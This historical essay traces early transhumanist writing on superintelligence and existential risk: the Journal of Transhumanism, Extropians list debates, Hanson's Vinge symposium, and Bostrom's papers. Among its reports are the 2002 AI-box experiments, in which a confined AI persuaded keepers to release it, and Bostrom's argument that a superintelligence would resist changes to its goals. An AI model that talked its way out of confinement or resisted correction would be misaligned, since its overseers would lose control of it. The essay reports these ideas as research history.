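| 8 | March 2002 | Glenn Cartwright and Adam Finkelstein | "Symbionics", the linking of minds with electronics |
| 9 | March 2002 | Nick Bostrom | Existential risks |
| 10 | March 2002 | Mark Walker | The future of philosophy |
| 11 | April 2002 | Robert Freitas and Christopher Phoenix | A nanotechnological replacement for blood |
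| 12 | September 2002 | Milan Ćirković | The practical importance of cosmological forecasts |

The journal published nothing in 2000, and five of the twelve papers came out in 2002. It averaged fewer than three papers a year, so whatever its standards, it could not have filled much of the gap left by the philosophy and AI journals.

Judging by their subjects, four of the papers concern superintelligence or extinction: Moravec's, Hanson's first, Sandberg's and Bostrom's. Moravec's only loosely qualifies, since it did not go beyond human-level machines. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) argued that explosive growth would need a technology broad enough to raise the return on even the worst investment anyone made. He thought that no single invention was likely to do this soon, but that existing trends might bring such growth in about a century and a half.

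The journal covered the whole range of transhumanist interests, of which machine intelligence was only one. Only Bostrom made extinction his subject. Two papers were about cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. One was the survey that Hanson (1998) announced to the mailing list that December, in which 517 people answered questions over the internet. Those who claimed to know most about cryonics did not know more than the others.

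### Editors who were also authors

Blackford, who had been editor-in-chief since January 2008, listed his predecessors in *Transhumanism and The Journal of Evolution and Technology* (2014) as Bostrom, Hanson, Walker and Hughes, in that order. The journal's own history lists the same five people but puts Walker last, as the present editor. Walker has therefore held the post twice, and the history leaves out his first term.

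Five of the first twelve papers were by people who edited the journal at some time: two by Hanson and one each by Hughes, Bostrom and Walker. They did not necessarily accept their own work. Hanson submitted his first paper while Bostrom was probably still editor, and Bostrom had stepped down more than three years before his own paper appeared. Without a date for Hanson's handover to Walker, it is impossible to tell whether Hanson was editor when his second paper came out in September 2001, or whether Walker was when his came out in March 2002.

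Many academic editors publish in their own journals, usually leaving the decision to a colleague, but in a field this small the colleague was likely to be a friend or collaborator. The same few people wrote the papers, reviewed them and ran the journal. Sandberg reviewed Moravec's paper and later contributed one of his own, while Hanson was at different times a commentator, an author and the chief editor.

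The habit continued. Bostrom (2005) published *A History of Transhumanist Thought* in the journal three years after his paper on existential risks appeared there, and Hanson and Hughes published a debate there in 2007. Blackford wrote several editorials and book reviews while he was editor, but editors commonly write such pieces.

### How "Existential Risks" came to appear there

The journal's best-known paper began as a talk Bostrom gave in April 2001 to a small group at a gathering in Palo Alto organised by the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology. He then posted a longer version on the web. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he asked readers of Foresight's website for comments and wondered whether the draft might develop into one of the institute's white papers.

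"Existential Risks" came out in the journal instead, in March 2002, when Bostrom was in the philosophy department at Yale. He did not mention trying to publish it in an established journal, either in that note or in the acknowledgments, so its publication in this journal is not evidence that established ones rejected work on extinction.

Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four kinds:

- In a *bang*, intelligent life dies out suddenly, through an accident or a deliberate act.
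- In a *crunch*, human life continues but can never develop into a more advanced form.
- In a *shriek*, a more advanced form of life does arise, but it represents only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
- In a *whimper*, an advanced civilisation gradually loses almost everything we value.

He ranked the possible bangs roughly by how likely he thought they were. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, as might be expected in a talk at Foresight, and nuclear war second. Third was the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off, and fourth was a badly programmed superintelligence. He imagined that a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem might turn all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who had asked. Overall, he thought it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential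 disaster below 25%.

Bostrom's paper had more readers before publication than most. He thanked several anonymous referees, which is good evidence that the journal sent it out for review. Oxford's archive, where a copy has been available since 2008, classifies it as peer reviewed. Bostrom also thanked nineteen people by name, including Leslie. Three of the others, Hanson, Freitas and Ćirković, wrote for the journal in 2001 or 2002.

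Blackford claimed in 2008 that other writers frequently cited the journal's articles, but he gave no numbers. *Endgame Philosophy* calls Bostrom's essay "Existential Risks" "foundational", even though it attacks his definition of existential risk. *Extinction, Human*, an encyclopedia entry, also cites the essay. Its bibliography includes Leslie's book and Bostrom's own *Anthropic Bias*, both from Routledge, but "Existential Risks" appears in a separate list of internet resources, so at least one editor did not class it with ordinary academic publications.

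### The change of name

The journal must have changed its title to the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* before November 2004, the date its own history gives for both the new title and the takeover by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The contents list ending with the October 2003 issue has the copyright notice "© 2003 Journal of Evolution and Technology", above a separate notice for 2004 that names the institute as publisher. Blackford's account fits this better, because he gave November 2004 only as the date of the move to the institute.

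Hanson was still using the original title when he announced the third volume at the end of December 1998, so the change came between then and late 2003. The journal's title in March 2002 is harder to determine. Bostrom's website and the Oxford archive both give the newer title for "Existential Risks", but somebody later relabelled even the earliest papers. The web copy of Moravec's article has *Journal of Evolution and Technology* above the date 1998, although Carnegie Mellon's record of the article keeps the original title. The web copy of Hanson's article has the new title at the top and the old one at the bottom.

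These labels can mislead anyone studying the period. A reader who finds Moravec's paper under the later title might not realise that a transhumanist association published it. The Oxford record has a similar mistake. It lists the institute as the publisher of "Existential Risks", which came out more than two years before the institute took over.

The journal kept its second title, the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, until at least late 2019, and is now the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*. Its subjects have become much broader. Under its second title, it later published special issues on religion, Nietzsche, the rights of non-human persons and a guaranteed basic income. An undated Internet Scout notice, *journal of evolution and technology*, describes the subjects as "somewhat edgy" but the authors as reputable people from universities and research institutions.

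The journal began to cover superintelligence more regularly only after the subject had started to attract attention elsewhere. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel published "Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials" in December 2015. Two months later, the philosopher Nicholas Agar responded to fears of superintelligence in general with "Don't Worry about Superintelligence".

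## What did mailing lists, personal websites and preprints carry?

The *Journal of Transhumanism* published so few papers that most of the discussion of superintelligence took place elsewhere on the internet, where people could take part without an editor's approval. The main forum was the Extropians mailing list, which grew out of the magazine *Extropy*. Max More, a British philosopher who had moved to California, started the magazine with Tom Morrow in 1988. In 1992 they founded the Extropy Institute, which promoted an optimistic and, at first, strongly libertarian form of transhumanism.

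In 1994 the edited magazine *Extropy* published Hanson's "If Uploads Come First", about a world in which engineers learn to *upload* people, by copying their minds onto computers, before anyone works out how to write an artificial mind. Hanson expected uploads to multiply until wages fell close to the cost of running one more copy. By 1998 the magazine had moved to the web as *Extropy Online*.

The list was faster, and nobody screened the messages. A member emailed a shared address, everyone on the list received the message, and anyone could reply. Members also linked to longer work on the web. In June 1998, *Volume 2 of the JTH!* (Bostrom, 1998) announced Hanson's journal paper on explosive growth and invited members who felt competent to send comments. A month later, one member asked another to explain a remark about superintelligence, and Hanson (1998) answered with the address of an essay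 on a personal page at the California Institute of Technology.

### Drafting a FAQ

Members could also use the list to write a document together. On 11 July 1998, *Let's work on the FAQ!* (Bostrom, 1998) proposed 28 questions and objections for an FAQ about transhumanism. One objection was that armies would use the new technologies and might cause human extinction. The questions included how superintelligent machines would treat people and whether transhumanism was a cult.

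Bostrom suggested that members first correct the FAQ's list of questions. He would then post the questions in four batches of seven, and anyone could send in answers. He wanted full answers of about two paragraphs, and also witty "one-liners" for debates and interviews. Three or four experienced transhumanists would turn the answers into a draft and send it back to the mailing list.

Greg Burch (1998), an attorney and a director of the Extropy Institute, answered a batch of questions on 16 August. He dated the World Transhumanist Association to 1997, a year too early, and his own institute to 1988, the year the magazine was founded. Burch warned that he was listing organisations from memory, and the mistakes were minor, but his answers went to every member before anyone had checked them. More than fifty people commented on drafts, and Bostrom produced the final text with contributions from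 Pearce, More, Sandberg and others.

Bostrom (1998) posted the superintelligence entry in *FAQ* on 4 August. It is more urgent about danger than his paper on the subject. He wrote that people needed to think hard, before superintelligent machines arrived, about how to make them benefit humans and not harm them, and that this might be "the most important task the human species will ever face". He thought computer scientists could not work this out alone and would need help from economists, philosophers, military strategists, legislators and even science-fiction writers. He also repeated Good's line about the last invention, without mentioning Good.

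### The symposium on Vinge's singularity

Hanson wanted a more disciplined discussion than the list usually produced. He thought conversations about the singularity covered so much ground that nobody examined any one version closely. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, and thirteen did (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). The comments had a 1,500-word limit and were already on Hanson's Berkeley website when he announced an open discussion (Hanson, 1998, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*). Vinge wrote a reply, and anyone could join the open discussion on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September.

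Hanson sent invitations well beyond the list's regular members, writing to Good, Minsky, Moravec, Drexler, the physicists Freeman Dyson and Frank Tipler, and the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long. Several science-fiction writers commented. One of them, David Brin, compared belief in the singularity with Marxism, Freudianism and the enthusiasm for nuclear power in the 1950s, each of which had led bright people to expect some branch of knowledge to transform human life. He still considered a singularity very likely.

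Bostrom's comment distinguished three claims that people called the "singularity": that progress would become almost vertical, that superintelligence would arrive, and that nobody could predict what came afterwards. He rejected the third. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and thought its makers' values would largely determine what it did there. He saw no reason why a very intelligent machine should choose worthy goals for itself, and said its sole purpose might be to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. His later paperclip example, which made the same point, became far better known.

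List members had been working on the problem of prediction for at least a year. In September 1997 Dan Clemmensen, following Vinge, defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom (1997) replied that this definition made the singularity relative to the observer. If Bostrom found a way to make a meaningful prediction about what lay beyond that point, the singularity would not happen for him, even if computing power exploded as everyone expected.

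Hal Finney, a regular on the list, criticized the analogy behind the claim, that later minds will be to us as we are to insects (Finney 1998). He pointed out that insects probably don't understand anything, so their failure to understand people proves little. He thought the fair test was whether an insect's instincts, which amount to a crude model of the world, work when it meets a human, and they often do. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people who might catch them, and lice and cockroaches do well around humans. People might similarly make a few simple and correct predictions about minds far beyond their own.

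Vinge had by then weakened his claim. On 7 September, Hanson (1998) wrote in *Singularity* that Vinge had mostly convinced him that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and that Vinge's new phrase, "qualitatively less understandable", was hard to object to. The weaker claim was an improvement because people could accept it and still think about what superintelligent machines would do.

### Three hours on the speed of progress

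The exchange that followed shows the list at its best. It comes from the fifteen posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) that Hanson later put on his website. Hanson took Vinge to be saying that progress speeds up as processors do. He pointed out in reply that progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while the human brain ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century "without much increase in rates of progress".

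Finney answered that there might be a threshold, and that the computing power available was perhaps "still too small to make a significant contribution". He suggested comparing the total power of all computers with that of all human brains. On current trends, computers would make up most of the combined total within a few decades. If their problem-solving methods were also as good as ours, humanity's ability to solve problems might grow thousands or millions of times over.

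Hanson replied three hours later that this was a plausible way to think about growth. Even if computing power kept growing at its present rate once it dominated the economy, he calculated, the economy would have "maybe a doubling time of every two years". The world economy was then doubling about every fifteen years, so this would be an enormous change, but he doubted it was as fast as Vinge had in mind. The exchange turned a loose claim about speed into one with a number that other people could dispute.

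On 16 September, Vinge said he had reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued, and progress after that would be harder to understand than progress before it. He left open whether there would be a "hard takeoff", a "soft takeoff" or no singularity at all. If he had to bet, he would bet on a very hard takeoff in a world with small processors everywhere. He thought the next most likely outcome was that programmers would never learn to manage complex software, and so there would be no singularity.

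About half an hour later, Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle". He concluded that Vinge was saying little more than that big changes would follow the arrival of superhumans, and that Vinge would not defend his opinions about when or how fast this would happen. Hanson had already complained that members expected great change but disagreed about what it was and why they expected it, so that "no one view is subject to enough critical analysis to really make progress".

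Yudkowsky thought Hanson had set the debate up badly. Hanson (1998) quotes Yudkowsky's objection that Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to argue about until someone supplied a specific model whose assumptions others could challenge. In the same exchange, Yudkowsky said that Vinge had noticed the singularity rather than invented it. He said he was asking about "Earth's Singularity", and that facts about the Earth were easier to obtain than facts about Vinge. Hanson's rule kept people on one subject, but only if whoever proposed the idea was willing to be specific.

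Damien Sullivan objected on different grounds, arguing that superintelligences had already arrived. He wrote that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet companies build them. A chief executive has an ordinary human mind but makes decisions that rest on a superhuman amount of work by others. Direct links between brains might make such organisations more efficient, but he expected the process to stay the same.

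### What people put on their own websites

A website suited long arguments better than an email did. The author decided what to post and could change it or take it down at any time. Readers who wanted to respond had to write to the author or post to a mailing list.

Hanson's best-known essay of this kind is "The Great Filter", which he posted in 1996 and revised in September 1998. It starts from the fact that we see no sign of other civilisations, although one that spread through space should be visible from far away. Hanson listed nine steps from a suitable star system to such an expansion, including the first reproducing molecules, complex cells, sexual reproduction and large-brained animals that use tools. At least one step must be extremely improbable. We have been lucky if that step is behind us, but if it is ahead, something nearly always stops civilisations like ours before they spread,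 and extinction is an obvious candidate. Finding that life had evolved independently on another planet would therefore be bad news, because it would make the early steps look easy. Hanson published the essay himself, though its argument matters as much to the study of extinction as anything the *Journal of Transhumanism* printed before 2002.

In October 1997, Bostrom's *Foundations of Transhumanism* announced a web page of works he had selected for "academic transhumanists". He included some non-academic works, such as Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, because they were the best available on their subjects. Where he found nothing suitable, he sometimes included a short paper of his own until something better turned up.

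Yudkowsky wrote more for the web than any of them. In 1996, at seventeen, he posted "Staring into the Singularity", which contains the argument about computers that double their speed in ever shorter periods. By 1998 he had moved on to design. "Coding a Transhuman AI" was about a *seed AI*, a program able to understand and rewrite its own code.

That essay led to an argument on the list about values. Yudkowsky accused Bostrom of contradicting himself by saying that a sufficiently intelligent machine could recognise good and bad, and then that programmers should build in a particular moral system. On 7 December 1998, Bostrom (1998) replied that a superintelligence could work out what people meant by words like "good", even if nobody had ever defined them, and how they intended the words to apply to particular cases. But understanding a moral system is different from wanting to follow it, and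 Bostrom thought programmers still had to build in the desire to follow it.

Yudkowsky later came to believe that somebody must design the machine's goals. *Creating Friendly AI*, which the Singularity Institute put on its website in 2001, is a book-length proposal for a machine that would remain benevolent while it rewrote itself. Yudkowsky had helped found the institute the year before, so again no independent publisher or editor had to approve the work. Goertzel (2015), comparing Yudkowsky's ideas with Bostrom's, noted that Yudkowsky's were spread over list posts, blog posts and online essays.

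In 2000 Yudkowsky started his own mailing list, SL4. The name stands for "shock level four", the top of a scale he had devised for how startling most people would find an idea about the future. The Extropians discussed everything from politics to life extension, while SL4 was for people who already accepted that superintelligence was possible and wanted to talk about what would follow.

In 2002 Yudkowsky tested Vinge's claim that a confined machine could talk its way out, and reported the results on the SL4 mailing list. He played the machine and a volunteer played its keeper in typed conversations lasting at least two hours. Two keepers agreed to let him out. The rules kept the conversations secret, so list members could not examine his arguments or tell whether they would have worked on anyone else.

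### A preprint and its versions

Bostrom's "How Long Before Superintelligence?" passed through nearly all these channels. In *Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) told the Extropians on 5 October 1997 that he was writing a paper on superintelligence. The paper would first explain why most of them thought superintelligence might arrive within 30 or 40 years, and then discuss what it might do and whether people could control it. He also asked them whether a human brain would be a superintelligence if it ran fast enough, and whether a dog's would.

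He argued that a person with enough paper, time and patience can carry out any computation, so a sufficiently fast person following the right program could do whatever a superintelligence does. He joked that even poodles might manage it. He would train twenty of them to press a paw in response to coloured lights, upload their brains, and take the majority answer at each step, since bored dogs make mistakes. In this example, the intelligence comes from the program.

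Bostrom (1997) had finished version 1.1 of the paper by 10 December. A copy survives on another person's website, so readers can see what he changed, including the definition of superintelligence.

| Date | Where | Wording | Other points |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1997 | Version 1.1 | "much smarter than the best human brains" | Any hardware will do |
| August 1998 | FAQ entry | "greatly outperforms the best human brains" | Need not be conscious; may be weak or strong |
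| Revised October 1998 | Bostrom's website | "much smarter than the best human brains" | Need not be conscious; companies don't count |
| 2014 | The book *Superintelligence* | "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" | No longer compared with the best humans |

All four versions require superiority in practically every field. In the FAQ, Bostrom defined weak superintelligence as a human-like mind running faster, and strong superintelligence as one that is also better in kind. He used the dog example again to illustrate the difference, saying that no increase in speed would make a dog's brain equal to a human one. The term "weak superintelligence" is not in version 1.1 but is in the text on his website, so the distinction appeared in the FAQ before any surviving version of the paper.

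Bostrom may also have excluded companies because of the list. In the later text, he says that a company or the scientific community is not a superintelligence, because it is not an intellect and does many things worse than a person. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Sullivan had argued the opposite six weeks before the October revision, but Bostrom did not mention him and could have added the passage for another reason.

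In print, Bostrom wrote of machines "far outstripping" humans in general intellectual ability (*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2003). The original definition compared machines with the best human brains, so a machine had to beat the finest physicist at physics and the finest diplomat at diplomacy. The 2014 wording compares the machine with humans in general, although "greatly" still requires a large margin.

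Bostrom changed the passage on danger more than the forecast, whose dates and estimates of the brain's power are the same in both versions. In version 1.1 he wrote about containing "artilects", a word for artificial intellects that he took from the computer scientist Hugo de Garis, and mentioned de Garis's prediction of a war between people who wanted to build them and people who did not. He later removed both the word and the prediction, and raised the question of the machines' motives instead. In the conclusion, he replaced a guarantee of "perpetual obedience" with one that the machines would never harm human beings.

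Bostrom also became more careful about neuroscience. In version 1.1 he called one simple learning rule "perfectly scaleable", meaning that it would work as well in a large network as in a small one. Later he said only that it might have better scaling properties than the usual method. In the later version, he also added a bracketed correction to a quotation from Moravec, who had written that computer power per dollar "fell" when he meant that it rose. Bostrom didn't indicate who had found the error.

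After October 1998 Bostrom left the paper mostly unchanged but added postscripts. In August 2000 he thought hardware was ahead of schedule, because IBM expected its Blue Gene computer to exceed 10¹⁵ operations a second by about 2005. In October 2005 he reported that the fastest machine had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴, only a quarter of the speed IBM had expected. It still passed the lower estimate for the brain within the period he had originally predicted. He admitted that much of the paper could do with rewriting. The last postscript, added in March 2008, contains his doubts about 2033.

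A referee might have questioned a calculation in the 2005 postscript. A Swiss project planned to simulate 10,000 neurons on a computer performing 22.8 × 10¹² operations a second, and Bostrom estimated that the whole brain would require about 2 × 10¹⁹. With the 10¹¹ neurons he assumed in the paper, the answer should be about 2 × 10²⁰. He may have been thinking of the cortex alone, which has far fewer neurons, but he wrote "the entire brain".

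Bostrom treated other papers the same way. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom (1997) proposed a new kind of philosophy aimed at prediction. He dated the text 9 April 1997, with changes that October and in September 1998. Readers can see from such dates that a text changed, but they can't see which parts changed. Anyone who quotes the web version of "How Long Before Superintelligence?" as a 1998 paper may be quoting words that Bostrom wrote later.

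Bostrom gives the source of his paper's first printed version as volume 2 of the *International Journal of Futures Studies*, 1998. García Landa's *A Bibliography of Literary Theory, Criticism and Philology* has "Future" instead of "Futures" and lists no other article from the periodical. According to its archive, the similarly named *Journal of Futures Studies* published its second volume in November 1997 and May 1998. The dates fit, but any annual journal founded in 1997 would be expected to reach its second volume in 1998, and nothing else connects the two. It remains unclear who edited the periodical that printed Bostrom's paper or whether it used referees, and its name alone is no reason to treat the paper as peer reviewed.

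Bostrom did get comments before publication, and named five people whose suggestions had been especially helpful: Finney, Hanson, Sandberg, Carl Feynman and Peter McCluskey. All five were on Hanson's list of people to invite to the Vinge symposium. They were capable readers, but they already took the subject seriously. But when Bostrom wrote about intelligent machines for *Futures*, an established journal, he had to answer five commentators in print, which he did in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*.

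### The planned reader, and what survived

Some members wanted to publish a book. On 20 October 1998, Thom Quinn's *Last Call for Papers* (Quinn, 1998) invited essays for *The Philosophy of Transhumanism: A Reader*, which he and Bostrom would edit. Quinn said the purpose was to get transhumanism recognised as "a legitimate philosophy, world-view, and lifestyle", and that a plain title would help people find the book in libraries. The editors would take only the best essay on each topic. Authors would keep their copyright, and everyone would share equally in the profits, which Quinn was "very certain" the book would make.

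The deadline was 1 November, twelve days away. He did not name a publisher, and the book seems never to have appeared. The call was at least an attempt to select contributions, which the list did not do, though both judges were committed transhumanists.

Part of the Vinge symposium eventually appeared in a different book, *The Transhumanist Reader*, which More and Natasha Vita-More edited and an academic publisher brought out in 2013. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) contains 24 pages of the symposium, with comments by eight contributors, including Bostrom, Hanson, More and Sandberg. Their comments had been on Hanson's website for fifteen years by then, first at Berkeley and later at George Mason University, where he had become a professor.

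The ordinary posts survived largely because other people copied them. The site that held the main Extropians archive was set to keep search engines from indexing it, so Google searches did not find the messages. Wei Dai had the archive copied to his own site and submitted the copy to Google. The copy goes back to 1996, although there was some doubt about whether members had meant the posts from before 1998 to become public.

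## Which papers by the same authors did established journals accept?

Bostrom was writing for leading philosophy journals while he was posting to the Extropians list. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists 24 journal papers dated 1998 to 2005. The table gives the fifteen most relevant to extinction, machine intelligence or transhumanism, plus a conference paper from 2003.

| Subject | Date | Paper | Outlet |
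|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1999 | "The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking" | *Mind* |
| Probability | 2000 | "Observer-Relative Chances in Anthropic Reasoning" | *Erkenntnis* |
| Probability | 2001 | "The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe" | *Synthese* |
| Probability | 2002 | "Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds" | *Journal of Philosophy* |
| Probability | 2003 | Reply to Ken Olum on the doomsday argument, with Milan Ćirković | *Philosophical Quarterly* |
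| Probability | 2003 | "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?" | *Philosophical Quarterly* |
| Probability | 2005 | Reply to Brian Weatherson on the simulation argument | *Philosophical Quarterly* |
| Probability | 2005 | "How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?", with Max Tegmark | *Nature* |
| Value | 2003 | "Astronomical Waste" | *Utilitas* |
| Value | 2003 | "Human Genetic Enhancements: A Transhumanist Perspective" | *Journal of Value Inquiry* |
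| Value | 2005 | "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" | *Bioethics* |
| Machine intelligence | 1998 | "How Long Before Superintelligence?" | *International Journal of Futures Studies* |
| Machine intelligence | 2003 | "When Machines Outsmart Humans" | *Futures* |
| Machine intelligence | 2003 | "Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously" | *Futures* |
| Machine intelligence | 2003 | "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" | Conference volume |
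| Extinction in general | 2002 | "Existential Risks" | *Journal of Evolution and Technology* |

Philosophie.ch's *Nick Bostrom*, a separate bibliography, lists the same journals, volumes and years as the CV for the three earliest philosophy papers, but its final page number for the *Mind* paper is one higher. The CV has at least one error, naming the wrong assumption in the title of the reply to Olum. In *Papers by Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom gives it as the "Self-Indication Assumption".

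### Extinction as a puzzle about probability

Philosophers had long studied how evidence should change a person's beliefs, and the doomsday argument of Leslie and Carter is a problem of that kind. Suppose either 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live, and you give the smaller total a 1% chance. You then take into account that you are among the first 200 billion. That was certain if the smaller total is right, but it had a one in a thousand chance if the larger total is right and you could equally well have been anyone who ever lives. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief, then raises the probability of the smaller total from 1% to about 91%.

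The doomsday argument uses routine arithmetic, but its assumption that you are a random sample of everyone who will ever live is doubtful. Philosophers could debate that assumption without forecasting any weapon or machine. Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver published what they called a refutation in *Mind* in 1998, and Bostrom answered them there a year later, without predicting that humanity would soon die out. In his annotated list, he calls the argument inconclusive, "although not for any trivial reason".

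His other papers on probability examined the same kind of reasoning. In *Erkenntnis* he asked whether the right probability for an event can depend on who is asking. In *Synthese* he imagined Adam and Eve resolving to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. The child would lead to billions of descendants. By doomsday reasoning, Adam and Eve would be improbably early among so many people, so they should confidently expect the deer. Bostrom and Ćirković argued against Olum, who had claimed that one's own existence is evidence that many observers exist, which would cancel the doomsday argument. The *Journal of Philosophy* paper was about testing cosmological theories in which the universe is so large that every possible observation occurs somewhere.

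In "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?", Bostrom argued that at least one of three claims is true: civilisations like ours almost always die out before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors, those that could run them almost never do, or we are almost certainly living in one. The paper depends on speculation about future computers and uses the same estimates of the brain's computing power as his forecast of superintelligence. *Philosophical Quarterly* published it, so the journal was evidently willing to print such estimates to support an argument about what people can know.

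Two years later, *Nature* published a one-page paper by Bostrom and Tegmark on disasters that would destroy the Earth, such as a collapse of the vacuum of space. They pointed out that the Earth's survival so far is poor evidence of safety, since nobody would be here to notice otherwise. Instead, they used the Earth's relatively late formation to conclude that such natural disasters happen to a planet less than once in a billion years.

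### Extinction as a question of value

"Astronomical Waste" suited *Utilitas* because the journal specialises in utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about as much well-being as possible. Bostrom argued that a settled universe could support a vast number of happy lives, which are lost while settlement is delayed. He concluded that a utilitarian should nevertheless care far more about safety than speed, because cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. His new term, "existential risk", had reached a philosophy journal by 2003, the year after "Existential Risks" came out.

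Journals also accepted Bostrom's papers on transhumanism. The *Journal of Value Inquiry* printed one with "transhumanist" in its title. *Bioethics* published "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity", and its editors later chose the paper for an anthology of the journal's best work from two decades. Bostrom could join a debate ethicists were already having about whether people should use medicine to improve healthy bodies and minds.

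### "When Machines Outsmart Humans"

An established journal outside philosophy and AI also accepted a paper on machine intelligence, Bostrom's *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000). In it he gave a milder version of his earlier forecast. He wrote mainly about human-level machines, allowed until about 2050 for them to arrive and did not mention extinction. He thanked the same five people as in the 1998 paper and took his graph of computing power from Moravec's article in the *Journal of Transhumanism*.

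The web copy has a copyright date of 2000, and Bostrom later said that he wrote the article in 1999. *Futures*, a journal for the study of long-range social and technological change, did not publish the article until 2003.

Bostrom divided the problem into hardware, software, and a way for the machine to sense and affect its surroundings. He called the last part trivial because cameras, speakers and robot arms already existed. For hardware, he kept his earlier range for the brain's computing power. The fastest supercomputer ran at about a tenth of the low end of that range, and he expected its successors to reach the high end before 2019.

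Software was harder to forecast, and Bostrom suggested two ways to develop it. Engineers could copy the brain's methods of learning, as he had suggested before, and then educate the machine like a toddler. Or they could use nanotechnology to record every neuron and synapse in a frozen brain, then simulate that brain without understanding how higher thought works.

He again expected machines to pass human level quickly, and calculated that within fourteen years they could be thinking more than a hundred times faster than people. He acknowledged that further improvements might become harder to find. People could copy artificial minds at almost no cost, so there might soon be a great many speeding up research in other fields. The machines could also form plans of their own, so economists might have to class them as labour instead of capital.

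*Futures* printed the article with five commentaries, and Bostrom replied in the next issue. In the reply, Bostrom reduced his case to three claims:

1. There is a substantial probability that machines will outsmart humans within fifty years.
2. This would have immense consequences for many important areas of human concern.
3. People should therefore give the possibility serious attention.

The claim about probability is stronger than the article's conclusion, which was only that nobody had good grounds for dismissing the possibility.

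Ellen Jenkins agreed that the subject deserved attention but rejected the forecast. She thought Bostrom had mistaken progress on AI's practical goals for progress towards "autonomous, hyper-intelligent beings". He answered that his forecast did not assume that most researchers were trying to build such beings. Jenkins was also astonished that he thought cameras and robotic limbs could enable a machine to deal with the world, when culture and emotion shape so much of human experience. Bostrom replied that people with severe sensory or motor impairments can still develop normal minds. That is good evidence that a human brain can manage with very little input, but weaker evidence about a computer, which lacks a brain's inherited structure. He conceded that "outsmart" was a poor word because it suggested machines plotting against people.

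Steve Fuller, a sociologist of science, accepted Bostrom's forecast but doubted that the machines would matter so much. He thought that history depends on what a critical mass of reasonably well-off people know and can use, and that Bostrom had given no reason to expect ordinary middle-class people to have superhuman computers. Bostrom replied that a few machines could have large effects through their inventions. His main example was the molecular assembler, a proposed device that would build products atom by atom, including copies of itself. His answer therefore depended on a second technology that nobody had built. Fuller also doubted that machines could solve genuinely new problems. Bostrom had a better reply to this objection, which was that a working copy of the brain would have every method that humans use.

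Jerry Ravetz, a philosopher of science, thought anyone familiar with the failures of large computer systems would stop fantasising about ever-smarter machines. Bostrom conceded that complexity might defeat traditional programs, which tend to fail completely when something goes wrong. But the brain works reliably even though its neurons are unreliable, and he hoped machines modelled on it would tolerate faults too.

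Graham Molitor seems to have accepted the article's main claims. He pointed out that there were faster supercomputers than the one in the article, and Bostrom explained that the figure dated from 1999. The publication delay had made the article look careless about the trend in computing speed that it relied on.

The final commentator, Rakesh Kapoor, thought people should not want such machines at all. In *Future as fantasy*, published in the same journal two years earlier, Kapoor (2001) had complained that Western and corporate interests dominated the study of the future. He asked in his commentary whether AI would help the 1.2 billion people living on less than a dollar a day, or do anything about climate change and war. Bostrom replied that a technology could be hugely valuable if it helped even slightly with one of these problems. He agreed that intelligent machines would bring considerable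 risks but said they might reduce others, and he left open whether total risk would rise or fall. He added that even if it rose, trying to slow the work might not make it safer.

Bostrom had to answer critics who did not share his interests, and the *Journal of Transhumanism* could rarely find such critics. But none of the objections he reports disputes his figures for the brain or account of neuroscience. Sandberg had examined both closely when he commented on Moravec's paper in 1998, so technical claims seem to have faced closer scrutiny at the small journal. Human extinction did not come up in Bostrom's reply either. Twelve years later, Brundage (2015) reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for *Futures* in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, which lists existential risk among its keywords.

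### "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence"

Bostrom's other new paper on machine intelligence in 2003 appeared somewhere much less prominent, as six pages of *Cognitive, Emotive and Ethical Aspects of Decision Making in Humans and in Artificial Intelligence*, a volume from the International Institute for Advanced Studies in Systems Research and Cybernetics. The institute was a Canadian non-profit that held a yearly conference in Baden-Baden, Germany, on subjects ranging from engineering to the arts. Specialists in philosophy and AI gave little weight to a conference that broad. Bostrom's CV also lists "The Ethics of Superintelligent Machines" in the institute's 2003 conference proceedings, which may be the same paper under another title.

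The paper contains an argument that philosophers could have debated. If a machine's top goal is X, and it can see that switching to goal Y would make X less likely, it has no reason to switch. Bostrom concluded that a superintelligence with a friendly top goal would keep it, while one designed only to make paperclips would resist any attempt to change that goal. He also argued that people should build superintelligence as soon as they could do so with great care, because it could help them survive other dangers such as nanotechnology.

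Bostrom had little room to defend any of this in six pages, and he called the paper "a cartoonish sketch of a few selected ideas". His evidence that a confined machine could talk its way out was Yudkowsky's web page about the two keepers who had released him. None of the paper's ten references is an article in an established academic journal. Even a philosophy referee sympathetic to the subject would probably have asked for much more support.

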